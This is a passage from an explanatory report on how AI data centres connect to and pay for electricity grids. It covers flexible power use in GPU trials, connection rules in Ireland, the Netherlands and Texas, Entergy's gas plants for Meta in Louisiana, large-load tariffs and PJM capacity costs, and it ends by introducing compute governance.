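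### Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland has adopted a rule much like the one FERC refused to let PJM impose. Data centres use more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity, and for several years the grid operator, EirGrid, accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the national regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, published a new connection policy that requires each new data centre to provide generation or storage, on the site or nearby, that matches the capacity it requests from the grid. This equipment must take part in the wholesale electricity market, so that other users also benefit from it.

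The site in the example would not meet that requirement, because its 400 MW plant would be smaller than its 500 MW demand. Ireland in effect counts the data centre's full demand, without subtracting on-site generation, and then requires it to bring an equal amount of supply. One regulator covers the whole country, so Ireland avoids the conflict between federal and state powers that defeated much of PJM's plan.

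The cheapest way to comply may be to burn gas, so the Irish regulator also requires new data centres to meet 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland. They have six years to reach this level. A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW would need about 700,000 megawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year. Supplying this would take about 270 MW of wind capacity, if the wind farms produce 30% of their maximum output on average. Because the requirement is annual, the data centre could still rely on gas during a windless week.

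The Netherlands relies more on non-firm service. Since 2025 its national grid operator, TenneT, has offered large users a cheaper contract that guarantees access for at least 85% of the hours in a year. TenneT can restrict their access for up to 15%, or about 1,300 hours. The user decides whether to run on batteries or generators during those hours or to do less work.

The Dutch contract eases crowded power lines without requiring anyone to build a power plant, which suits the Netherlands, where the main shortage is grid connections. It would do less for PJM, which is also short of generation. Ireland's policy adds supply, but it makes every new data centre pay for generation or storage, even those that could easily switch off for 15% of the year.

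## Whether AI data centres can reduce power use on request

Non-firm service lets a data centre connect sooner or pay less, but only if the site can cut its power use when the grid operator tells it to. The industry calls this ability flexibility. Describing it exactly requires four figures: how much power the site can cut, for how long, with how much notice, and how often. A 500 MW site that can cut 125 MW for three hours, with a day's notice, ten times a year, would help during a forecast heatwave. It would be little use when a nearby power plant shuts down unexpectedly, because the grid then needs the cut almost immediately.

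A data centre can slow or pause its computing, which means less work gets done in that time. It can send the work to a data centre elsewhere, which moves the demand but does not remove it. It can also keep every chip running on batteries or on-site generators, which costs money for equipment and fuel, and generators also cause emissions. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, counts all of these as flexibility, as do most researchers, so a data centre can count as fully flexible even if it never slows a chip.

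### How much room the grid has

Utilities build enough power plants and lines to meet demand in the few hours of the year when it is highest. Much of that equipment is idle the rest of the time. If new data centres stayed off the grid during those peak hours, more of them could connect before anyone built new plants.

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), estimated how much new load American power systems could serve if that load cut its use when demand was too high. The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that together serve 95% of American peak load. Average demand in these regions was about 53% of the peak. For each region, Norris and colleagues treated the highest summer and winter peaks on record as the most the system could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above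 the limit as power the new load would have to give up.

Suppose a region's record demand is 100 GW and new data centres add 10 GW. When everyone else is using 85 GW, the data centres can run at full power. At 92 GW they have to cut 2 GW to keep the total at 100 GW, and at 97 GW they have to cut 7 GW.

The study increased the new load until that load lost a set share of its potential annual energy use, averaged over the nine years.

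| Share of energy given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Hours with a cut of more than 25% | Hours with a cut of more than half | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 35 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 71 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 142 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 721 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

In the 0.5% case, the lost energy equals about 44 hours of complete shutdown a year, spread over 177 hours of mostly shallow cuts. Each cut lasts about two hours, so there would be more than 80 a year. PJM had the most room for new load in this case, at 18 GW. Texas had 10 GW, about 2% of the power developers had requested there by August 2026.

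These figures may be too high because the study did not model transmission lines or how quickly plants can change their output. A region could have enough power plants for a new data centre and still be unable to carry electricity to it. Norris and colleagues warn that their results are not an accurate estimate of the load that could be added. They also say the figures could be too low, chiefly because grid operators keep reserve plants beyond those needed to meet the record peak. That reserve is now thin in PJM, as its December 2025 capacity auction showed.

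Averaging over nine years also hides the bad years. Data centres might hardly have to cut their power use in a mild year, but grid operators have to plan for a long freeze, which could require deep cuts for days.

The study's method implies a stricter requirement than its averages suggest. In the record hour, existing customers use all the power the system is assumed to supply, so the new load has to fall to zero. A data centre that can give up only a quarter of its power would fall short in that hour and, in the 0.5% case, in about 70 other hours each year. Unless the reserve plants cover the difference, it would need batteries or generators as well as scheduling.

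### Trials on AI chips

Emerald AI has run the best-documented trials, with partners including Nvidia, Oracle and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. Emerald AI sells the software being tested, and Nvidia would sell more chips if data centres could connect to the grid sooner.

The first trial took place in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms that two local utilities set. On two days, the cluster had to cut its power by 25% during peak demand, hold the cut for three hours, and take 15 minutes to ramp down and up, without a surge afterwards when delayed jobs resumed. It met the terms on both days and in all 33 experiments the team ran.

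The software could cap the power of each GPU, pause a job, or give a job fewer GPUs. The team labelled each job by how much speed it could lose over three to six hours: nothing, 10%, 25% or 50%. In one mix of work, training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) took up 26 of the 32 servers. Twenty servers ran jobs that could lose half their speed, and only the six that answered requests ran jobs that could lose none.

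Every job stayed within its limit, but a job labelled for a 50% loss could run at half speed and still count as a success. The result depended on having enough such jobs, and the team had chosen the mix with advice from industry.

The team also measured power at the GPUs, not for the whole building. By Epoch AI's ratios for newer systems, GPUs account for about 41% of a large AI site's power, so a 25% cut in their draw alone would reduce the site's draw by only about 10%. The actual reduction would be larger, because GPUs that draw less power need less cooling and a paused job also uses less power in the rest of the server, but a utility would need that reduction measured at the site's main meter.

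A later trial in London tested faster and longer cuts in power use. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which used a 130 kW cluster of 96 newer Nvidia GPUs at a site run by the neocloud Nebius. Over five days, EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent the cluster more than 200 power targets across 22 events, some without warning. One event imitated the loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019, and the cluster cut its power by about 30% in 40 seconds. In others it held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. It met every target, and the highest-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed.

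The London software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish, whereas the Phoenix team had profiled each job beforehand. London is therefore better evidence for an ordinary working day. Its jobs were still all of the patient kind: training, fine-tuning and inference in batches. (Inference means running a finished model.)

The same team tried moving inference that users are waiting for from one site to another. It used two Oracle clusters of 80 GPUs and 60 kW each, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. When the team limited the power of the Ashburn GPUs for three hours, the system sent some requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Williams and colleagues say that 10% of "live" traffic moved, but a testing program had generated the requests. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin, which few people would notice.

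Moving work to another data centre also requires spare chips there. The Chicago site had some to switch on, but a company that has filled every data centre it can rent would have to keep some chips idle for this purpose or slow other work at the receiving site.

All of these clusters were tiny. The first phase of Hut 8's Beacon Point campus will draw nearly 4,000 times as much power as the London cluster. Software that can control 96 GPUs can probably control more, but a large site also has to coordinate its cooling and electrical equipment, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A drop of 150 MW in 40 seconds could also disturb the local grid. Some large sites can already cut most of their power use. Norris and colleagues cite a Bitcoin mine in Texas that cut its load by as much as 95% and in one month earned more from doing so than from mining. Bitcoin miners, however, can stop at any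 moment without losing work or disappointing a customer.

### What training and inference can give up

A training job runs for days or weeks and regularly saves its progress at a checkpoint, from which it can resume, so a three-hour pause delays the finished model by about three hours. This makes training the obvious thing to cut, but it is harder to cut when one run fills a whole campus. The Phoenix jobs used at most 64 GPUs each, so the software could slow some and spare others. A developer with a single campus-wide run has no less important jobs to pause and has to slow the entire run. In Phoenix, the initial training of models lost more speed under moderate power caps than fine-tuning or inference did.

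Inference varies more in how long it can be delayed. A company summarising a million documents overnight can wait, but someone talking to a chatbot needs a quick reply. As more of a site's work shifts from training to serving users, less of it can slow down, and the operator has to rely more on other sites, batteries or generators.

The rental price of a chip gives a rough idea of what an idle hour costs. In late November 2026, EconoTimes put the price of an Nvidia H100 at $3.10 an hour. Shutting a chip down completely for 50 hours a year, slightly more than in the Duke study's 0.5% case, would cost $155, or 0.6% of its annual rental income.

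The first phase of Beacon Point could hold about 141,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs. Even at the H100's price, which is probably too low for them, leaving them idle for 50 hours a year would cost about $22 million. This would save 25,000 megawatt-hours, at a cost of about $870 in lost computing for each. Fuel for a small gas turbine costs $36 to $40 per megawatt-hour, so an operator that already has back-up generators will usually prefer starting them to stopping the chips, if its air-pollution permit allows this. Buying generators only for those 50 hours makes less sense, because 500 MW at the $3.3 million per megawatt of SB Energy's plant in Ohio would cost $110 million a year over 15 years, before interest.

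The lost computing is small compared with the value of an early connection. Losing 50 hours a year over a 15-year lease adds up to 750 hours, or about 31 days. A tenant would lose as much computing if its building opened a month late, and waits for grid connections last years. This comparison leaves out some costs, such as refunds to customers and the work lost since the last checkpoint, but they would have to be very large to change the result.

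Few data centres have made this bargain, despite its apparent benefits. One reason is that utilities do not yet offer it in a standard form. Trabish (2026) reports in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that hyperscalers and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines in June. A developer gains nothing from flexibility if the utility still plans its lines for the site's full demand.

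### The landlord's promise and the tenant's computers

Leasing is another obstacle. At a powered shell, the landlord usually signs the agreement with the utility, but the tenant decides which jobs run. The landlord cannot cap a GPU's power or pause a training run, so it can only reduce power use by asking the tenant or switching off the power.

Switching off the power could breach the lease's service standards and entitle the tenant to rent credits. A lease that promised power 99.99% of the time would allow about 53 minutes a year without it, far less than 50 hours. The landlord can keep such a promise during a grid emergency by running its generators, because the tenant has paid for power from any source. Such leases therefore encourage the use of generators rather than slower computing, even where the tenant has work that could easily wait.

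The landlord and the tenant also have different incentives. An earlier grid connection lets the landlord collect rent sooner, and under a take-or-pay lease it would still collect the full rent while the chips stood idle. The tenant gains from opening early too, but once it has moved in, it alone bears the loss from each reduction in power use.

A lease could deal with this by repeating the utility's terms on the maximum cut, notice and number of hours, and those hours would not count as a failure by the landlord. The tenant would receive the grid operator's signal directly and choose which jobs to slow. If the tenant had not reduced its power use to the target by a set time, the landlord could open the breaker. Whoever caused a missed target would pay the penalty. The tenant would get lower rent, or a share of any payment from the grid operator, for each hour it cut its use.

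When the tenant is a neocloud, its customers run the jobs, so its contracts would need to pass the power reductions on to them, perhaps with a discount for jobs that can be slowed. The labels in the Phoenix trial could serve as a model. All the companies in the trials had agreed to cooperate, so the trials did not test what happens when a customer refuses.

No lease with this full set of terms appears to be public, though such leases may exist, since most are confidential. Published details of the large deals mainly cover rent, length, renewals and guarantees.

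### Texas's power to disconnect

A 2025 Texas law, *S.B. No. 6*, makes some cuts in power use compulsory and covers several stages of an emergency. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when millions of households lost power during Winter Storm Uri while nearby industrial sites kept running.

| Situation | Sites covered | What they must do | Notice and payment |
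|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT expects an emergency | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | Cut the amount they have sold to ERCOT until the emergency ends | At least 24 hours; paid |
| ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | Sites of at least 75 MW with back-up generators for half their demand or more | Run the generators or cut demand | ERCOT may warn that an order could come; no payment stated |
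| Utilities have to cut off customers | Most sites connected to high-voltage lines after 2025 | Allow the utility to cut their supply | Coordination where feasible; no payment stated |

The part of the law covering the last group contains no 75 MW minimum, although Utility Dive reports that the minimum applies there too. Sites in that group must have the necessary switching equipment before they connect. The law exempts certain critical industrial sites and gas facilities. Like the PJM plan that FERC rejected, the law treats new customers differently from existing ones, but in this case the state made the rule.

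The law leaves the details to the Public Utility Commission of Texas. In September 2026 the commission adopted its standards for connecting large loads, after dropping a non-refundable fee and extending some deadlines from its March proposal (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). For now, the governor's pause on new connections limits how many sites the cut-off rule can apply to.

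Sites beside an existing power plant face stricter terms. Under the rule published by the Texas Secretary of State, ERCOT has 120 days to study such a project and the commission then has 60 days to decide. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the standard conditions are that the data centre must be able to shut down completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without payment, and may not join any of ERCOT's paid programmes for cutting demand.

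The commission decided the first case in July 2026. It concerned a 260 MW data centre that Crusoe planned with Google in Armstrong County, beside a 265.5 MW wind farm called Goodnight. Another Crusoe data centre of about the same size was already allowed to share the wind farm's connection and had to shut down in an emergency. ERCOT wanted the second to shut down in an emergency too, for a total reduction of 525.5 MW.

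The companies called this double-counting because the wind farm could supply only half that amount. They argued that the law was meant to replace the power a plant stops sending to the grid, not to control every computer on the site. ERCOT replied that developers could otherwise pair huge data centres with token generators and leave most of the demand beyond its control.

The commission sided with ERCOT, and its reasoning is sound. If only the first data centre shut down, the second could use up to 260 MW of the wind farm's output, and as little as 5.5 MW would reach the grid. If both shut down, the grid gets everything the wind farm produces, as it did before the data centres arrived. The ban on paid programmes is harder to defend because it stops the site from selling small reductions in power use on ordinary hot days, which would help the grid without conflicting with the site's duty in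 an emergency.

Crusoe also argued that shutting down within 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. The commission answered that the developer had accepted this risk in return for faster access to the grid. The trials do not show whether such a shutdown would cause this harm, because none reported a cut of more than about 40%. Under the order, ERCOT should give an hour's notice "when practicable", which would leave more time to save checkpoints. Utility Dive reports that physical breakers can disconnect the site if the operator does not comply.

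In this case, the duty to shut down the data centre is also separate from the use of its computers. In March, Crusoe transferred the project to a special-purpose company, Ensign Infrastructure. White & Case says the transfer was meant to keep the liabilities off Crusoe's balance sheet. Ensign must now make sure that the data centre shuts down when required, while Google is the partner for whom Crusoe is developing the campus. The conditions bind any later owner of the site. It is not publicly known how the companies' contracts divide the cost of a shutdown.

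## Who pays for the power system when a tenant can leave

A data centre resumes buying electricity after an emergency shutdown, but if its tenant leaves for good, someone still has to finish paying for the power plants and lines the utility built for the site. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants for Meta's campus in Richland Parish. The plants should run for decades and the power contract lasts 15 years, but Meta has committed to rent the campus for only four years.

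### How a utility recovers its costs

A utility usually has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its area, so a state commission sets its prices. To build a power plant, the utility raises money from lenders and shareholders, then recovers it from customers over the plant's working life:

- annual cost = depreciation + return on the cost not yet recovered + running costs and taxes

Entergy first estimated that the three plants would cost $3.2 billion and expects to recover that over 30 years, according to *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026). Susan Stevens Miller, a lawyer at the environmental law group Earthjustice, filed the motion for two organisations that oppose the project. Spread evenly, depreciation would be $107 million a year. Assuming lenders and shareholders earn an average of 8%, their return in the first year would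 be $256 million. Customers would then owe $363 million that year before fuel, wages and taxes, and a little less each year afterwards.

A commission can refuse to let a utility recover money it spent imprudently. Miller cites a 2019 case in which South Carolina's regulator stopped a utility from recovering $1.96 billion it had spent on an abandoned nuclear project, because the company had withheld important information. But the test of prudence is what managers knew, or should have known, when they made the decision. A utility that builds a plant in good faith for a customer who later leaves may well pass that test, and its other customers then pay for the plant.

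### Cost causation

Regulators try to divide costs by cost causation, the principle that each customer should pay the costs it causes. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and 10 GW of demand, so each megawatt carries $100,000 a year, and a 1 GW data centre then connects.

If the existing plants and lines can serve the data centre, the same $1 billion is spread over 11 GW, so the charge falls to about $91,000 per megawatt and the other customers save a total of $91 million a year. If the utility instead needs new equipment costing $200 million a year, and charges everyone the same rate, the charge rises to about $109,000 per megawatt and the other customers pay $91 million a year more. The data centre pays only $109 million a year, although serving it added $200 million to the utility's annual costs.

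A data centre lowers other customers' bills when it adds less cost per megawatt than the existing average, and raises them when it adds more. Charging the data centre a separate, higher rate can prevent the increase as long as it keeps paying that rate.

It is harder to say who caused a cost when a new line serves several users. Under the settlement in Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), Entergy cannot charge other customers for grid upgrades that it needs "solely" because of Meta's campus. Utility Dive reports that Pennsylvania's standards for data centres cover costs that a project causes "in whole or in part". If a utility has to build a line for a data centre ten years earlier than it otherwise would have, the Louisiana wording could leave the whole cost with all customers, while the Pennsylvania wording could put it all on the data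 centre, even though others will use the line too. It would be fairer to charge the data centre for the extra cost of building the line early.

The owner of Meta's campus pays for the substations and nearby lines that connect it to Entergy's grid, which keeps their cost out of other customers' rates. But Entergy can recover the cost of a 60-mile line between two existing substations from all its customers, including the campus. The Lens, a New Orleans news site, puts the cost of that line at $550 million.

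### Three plants and three end dates

The Louisiana Public Service Commission approved the plants by four votes to one on August 20, 2025. It did so by accepting a settlement between Entergy, the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable-energy association (*Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session*, 2025). The three plants will have a capacity of 754 MW each, or 2,262 MW in total. Consumer, environmental and industrial groups objected, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

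The commission exempted Entergy from its usual competitive bidding requirement because Meta wanted power quickly. It approved the plants but not the power contract that justifies them, which Entergy never asked it to approve. The commission's staff said they were not endorsing the contract.

The contract is with Laidley, the company that owns the campus. It runs for 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions. Entergy expected it to start in December 2026. The table assumes that all three plants, which were still unfinished in November 2026, open at the end of 2028.

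| Commitment | Who is bound | Period | Latest end if extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease of the campus | Meta | 2029 to 2033 | 2049 |
| Power contract | Laidley | December 2026 to December 2041 | December 2056 |
| Paying for the gas plants | Entergy's customers | End of 2028 to end of 2058 | Not applicable |

Meta could leave the campus about eight years before the power contract ends, and the contract could end 17 years before customers finish paying for the plants. The unrecovered cost at any date is the original cost multiplied by the fraction of the 30 years that remains. The figures below use the $3.2 billion estimate and exclude the return to investors.

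| Payments from the campus stop | Years of depreciation recovered | Plant cost left |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2033, if Laidley breaks the contract when Meta leaves | 5 | $2.67 billion |
| December 2041, when the contract ends on time | 13 | $1.81 billion |
| December 2056, after all three extensions | 28 | $0.21 billion |

If the plants had opened on the day the contract began, $1.6 billion would be left in 2041, exactly half. The real figure may be closer to this than to $1.81 billion, because Entergy will set aside some of Laidley's early payments and use them to reduce later bills, but an overrun would raise it. One of the plants has already gone over its original budget, according to *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven* (Hawkins, 2026).

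At an 8% return, $1.81 billion of unrecovered cost would add about $252 million to customers' bills in the year after the contract ended. Entergy Louisiana has 1.1 million customers, so the average would be about $230 each, though large factories would pay much more and most households less.

That would be a loss only if nobody needed the plants. Entergy says they can serve everyone if Meta leaves after 15 years, because the utility will be retiring older and less efficient plants, Richland Today reports. The settlement gives some support for this. When Entergy applied, its long-term plan already included two combined-cycle plants, for 2041 and 2044, and two simpler gas turbines, for 2042 and 2043. If Laidley left on time, customers would take over 13-year-old plants at about the time they would otherwise have started paying for new ones, which could save them money.

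The argument is much weaker for an early departure. If Laidley stopped paying in 2033, Entergy would have 2,262 MW to spare eight years before it expected to need the first replacement. It has agreed to get the best value it can for any surplus, but prices might be low if other data centres were closing too.

It is weaker still for the next set of plants. Meta has asked for more than 5 GW for an expansion, and Entergy wants to build seven more gas plants to supply it. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, puts the transmission investment at about $13 billion, some 24 times the cost of the line approved in 2025. The group also wanted documents from Meta about the project, but in August the commission overturned a ruling that would have made Meta provide them, according to WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key* (2026). Meta had argued that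 the commission did not need the information and that releasing it could expose trade secrets.

The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on December 16. Opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote, saying the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas*). If all ten plants go ahead and Meta then leaves, Entergy could not rely on the four additions in its old plan to absorb them.

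### What the landlord's promise is worth

Laidley was a Meta subsidiary when the commission voted. Two months later, Meta announced that the asset manager Blue Owl was taking 80% of the project through a joint venture called Beignet, which now owns Laidley. Beignet had registered as a company on the day of the vote and had borrowed about $27 billion.

Laidley remains the customer under the power contract. In January 2026 Miller asked the commission to investigate whether the protections for other customers still worked. Her clients argued that Meta could now leave after four years, and that its guarantee was capped and might not bind it once it was no longer Laidley's parent. They also thought it was unclear whether Entergy or Beignet's lenders would be paid first if the project failed.

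The two sides answered each other at a hearing transcribed in the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *LPSC B&E Open Session February 25, 2026* (2026). Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, accepted that Laidley "does not have a balance sheet like Meta" and said this was why Entergy had asked for Meta's guarantee, which is unconditional and irrevocable. Entergy's lawyer added that the guarantee did not require Meta to be Laidley's parent, and that Meta would still owe the money if Laidley disappeared. The commission's lawyer had read an opinion from a New York law firm confirming that the guarantee was enforceable.

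Miller was right, however, that the guarantee then in force did not cover the power contract. It covered only Laidley's payments towards construction. Meta provides its guarantees in stages, and the amounts rise as Entergy spends more. The guarantee for the power contract was due just before that contract began, and Hand gave an assurance that Laidley would get no electricity without that guarantee.

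The commission followed its staff's recommendation to take no action. Davante Lewis, the only commissioner who had voted against the project, still had questions about Blue Owl but thought the guarantee offered significant protection.

On the evidence, the four-year lease does less damage than Miller's clients claimed. If Meta left, Laidley would still be bound by the 15-year contract, and Meta would have to cover Laidley's obligations up to the limit of its guarantee. Without Meta, Laidley's promise would be worth very little. Suppose a landlord owes its lenders $27 billion, and its campus sells for $20 billion after the tenant leaves. Lenders with a claim on the property would take the full $20 billion, and a utility owed a $1 billion exit fee would get nothing if it had no security. If the utility held $300 million in cash and a $500 million guarantee from a solvent company, it would recover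 $800 million, and its other customers might have to cover the remaining $200 million.

The utility has one advantage over other creditors, because a data centre is useless without electricity. A buyer who wanted to run the campus might agree to pay the old debts in return for a connection. But the utility loses this advantage if nobody wants the campus, which may happen in a weak market.

The settlement leaves some risk with Entergy's other customers, although Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, told the hearing that it put "all of the risk" on Entergy and none on them. Entergy bears the risk of its own imprudence, such as failing to collect a guarantee. But if it manages everything well and the campus still closes, the settlement entitles it to a reasonable opportunity to recover what it prudently spent on construction. Entergy can also ask the commission to let it recover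 any shortfall that appears when the money it has set aside from Laidley runs out. The settlement does not specify how an exit fee would be used, so the commission would have to approve a plan after Laidley had left.

### Large-load tariffs

Louisiana negotiated terms for a single customer. Other utilities use a large-load tariff, which sets standard terms for every very large user. Most such tariffs cover the minimum payment, the length of the contract, the fee for leaving early, and the collateral.

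Ohio's regulator approved one of the best-known tariffs, for American Electric Power's Ohio utility, in July 2025. A new data centre of more than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. The obligation lasts for up to 12 years, including up to four years for the site to reach full demand. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator approved terms for Dominion Energy that take effect in January 2027. Customers of 25 MW or more will sign 14-year contracts and pay for power lines based on at least 85% of their contracted demand, and for power plants based on at least 60%.

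Suppose a data centre contracts for 500 MW but fills slowly and uses only 200 MW.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Demand it pays for, lines | 425 MW | 425 MW |
| Demand it pays for, power plants | Set by its electricity supplier | 300 MW |
| Length of commitment | Up to 12 years | 14 years |

AEP Ohio does not own the power plants that supply its customers, so its tariff mainly protects its spending on lines and substations. Dominion also owns plants, and its minimum charge for them is lower than for lines and substations. This makes some sense, because Dominion can sell spare electricity to others but cannot easily move a substation. Even so, if the data centre used no electricity, Dominion would have to recover up to 40% of the cost of the plants built for the site from electricity sales or other customers.

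Neither contract lasts as long as a 30-year plant. Longer contracts would protect other customers better, but few tenants would commit for 30 years to a building whose chips wear out in about five. A utility could instead recover the cost faster. If Entergy recovered the $3.2 billion over 15 years, nothing would be left to recover at the end, but depreciation would double to $213 million a year. Laidley would pay more, and if it stayed for 30 years, it would have paid off the plants early.

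After Ohio adopted its terms, AEP Ohio's forecast of large loads fell by more than half. The study fee introduced with the minimum payments probably caused little of the drop, because a promise to pay for 425 MW for up to 12 years deters developers far more. Some developers may have moved their requests to other states, so the drop does not show how much demand disappeared.

A fair exit fee is also difficult to set. The utility needs to recover the unpaid cost of the equipment the departing customer leaves behind, minus whatever that equipment is worth to someone else. If the utility has yet to recover $60 million of a substation's cost and a new tenant takes the substation over the next month, a $60 million fee would let the utility collect the same money twice.

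Microsoft has made a similar complaint in Wisconsin. American Transmission Company (ATC) owns the high-voltage lines in the area, and Wisconsin Electric Power sells electricity to customers. The two affiliated companies negotiated the agreements for serving Microsoft's data centres without Microsoft. In filings reported by Utility Dive in August 2026, Microsoft told FERC that the early termination fee would give ATC an unjustified windfall and that large customers could pay twice for the same facilities. It also objected to letting ATC recover costs during construction, before the lines were working.

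Microsoft argued that the agreements would also fail to protect ordinary customers, because nothing in ATC's minimum charge stopped Wisconsin Electric from passing the cost on to them. The utilities replied that the agreements were designed to prevent this. Wisconsin's regulator thought the agreements were better than past practice but "far from fully responsive" to what FERC had asked for in June. Microsoft has an interest in a smaller fee, but the regulator's criticism suggests that the company is not simply trying to avoid its share.

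Collateral can cause disputes before a project begins. PowerHouse Hillwood, a joint venture that develops data centres, is suing over when it must pay a security deposit to ComEd, the utility in northern Illinois. It says that ComEd is using its monopoly power to block the project, and that ComEd's sister utilities impose different terms. A large early deposit deters speculators, but it also favours developers with wealthy parent companies over those that raise money once they have a tenant. Standard terms would at least let developers know in advance how much they must pay.

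### Costs that reach every customer

A data centre that pays for all its own lines can still raise other customers' bills by pushing up the price of capacity. PJM buys capacity in auctions, and nearly all sellers in an area receive the same price. Suppose a market buys 100 GW, and 1 GW of new demand raises the price by $10 per megawatt a day. The other customers would pay $365 million a year more. That is about three times the new customer's own capacity bill, which would be $120 million at a price of $330 per megawatt a day.

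PJM's prices have risen far more than that. The price for most of the region was about $29 per megawatt a day in the year from June 2024. PJM's independent market monitor, which checks its markets for abuse, estimated how much data centres added to the cost of the next three auctions.

| Year starting in June | Price per MW a day in most of PJM | Total cost | Part the monitor attributed to data centres |
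|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $270 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |

Over the three years, data centres accounted for $23.1 billion, or 49% of the total. The monitor reached these figures by recalculating each auction without the data centres and comparing the result with the actual cost. A price cap in the second and third auctions limited how much any extra demand could add to the total, so the falling share does not mean that the data centres' effect is fading.

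The method has weaknesses. It removes the data centres but keeps every power plant, although with less demand, owners would probably have closed more plants and built fewer. It also treats data centres as the last customers to arrive, although some had been there for years. Removing the same amount of demand from factories or air conditioners would have lowered the price by about as much. PJM had also changed how much capacity it credits to each type of plant, which reduced the supply it counted. At the Louisiana hearing, Sisung made a similar point about prices in general, blaming the closure of older plants and calling it "very oversimplistic" to name data centres as the cause.

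Despite these objections, the $23.1 billion remains a reasonable estimate of how much less everyone would have paid in those auctions without data centres, if nothing else had changed. The objections do make it an unreliable measure of how much data centres should be charged. Most of the growth in PJM's expected demand comes from data centres, so their effect on prices will probably remain large until new plants open.

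The effect on households is also easy to exaggerate. At the same hearing, Baton Rouge resident Keturah Butler-Reed blamed data centres for rising costs and described her grandmother's $676 utility bill. Meta's gas plants could not have caused that bill, because the settlement lets Entergy add their cost to rates only once they are running.

### When large users lower bills

The commission's lawyer, Dana Shelton, told the Louisiana hearing that Meta would be another customer sharing the cost of repairing an ageing grid and recovering from storms. This is the first case in the example above, in which a new customer helps pay for existing equipment.

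There is some evidence that this happens. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states whose electricity demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. This does not prove that the growth kept prices down, because data centres and factories prefer states where electricity is cheap. Much of the growth also came when many grids had spare capacity. PJM no longer has any to spare, and a customer that needs 2,262 MW of new gas plants is closer to the second case.

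A 2026 Duke University study, cited by Utility Dive, found that cutting data centres' peak demand by 1% to 2% could reduce electricity rates by 0.5% to 2.8%. A minimum payment weakens the incentive to make such cuts unless the tariff rewards them separately. A data centre that has to pay for at least 85% of its contracted demand saves nothing on that charge by using less than 85%.

### Pledges and a record of who asked for what

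Several disputes about cost involve companies that say they are willing to pay. Microsoft has signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge and says it is "fully committed" to paying for the infrastructure its data centres need, while contesting the bill in Wisconsin. These positions are consistent, but they show that a general promise to pay settles little. Paying for infrastructure also does not compensate other customers for higher capacity prices. Where a landlord signs the power contract, a tenant's pledge helps the utility only if the tenant backs it with a guarantee, as Meta has in Louisiana.

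In October 2026, the US Department of Energy proposed a more practical step in a rare filing with FERC about protecting PJM's customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The Department wants a way to track continuously whether each large project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". This would help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them.

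Suppose three developers each ask for 500 MW, and the region buys 1,500 MW of new generation. One developer then cancels and another builds only half. The cost of the unused 750 MW would probably fall on everyone unless a record linked the generation to the requests. With that record, the grid operator could charge two-thirds of the cost to the developer that cancelled and one-third to the one that built half. It could collect the money only if both had signed a commitment and provided collateral before the plants were ordered. The collateral is needed because a project company that has cancelled its only data centre is unlikely to have many other assets.

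## Who controls the computing power in a leased site

A utility needs to know who will pay for a data centre's power, while a government that wants to regulate AI needs to know who could detect that a dangerous model is being trained there and who could stop it. In a leased site, these may be different firms.

### The case for governing AI through computing power

Compute governance means using control over, or knowledge of, computing power to govern AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for it. The argument starts from the fact that data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control, because a developer can easily copy them and send them anywhere. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, and whoever owns them can keep other people from using them.

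Computing power has four properties that make it easier to govern. Officials can detect it, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. Its owner can withhold it from others. Anyone with the right records can count it, in chips, hours or operations. Very few firms design and make the most advanced chips, so a government has few companies to deal with.

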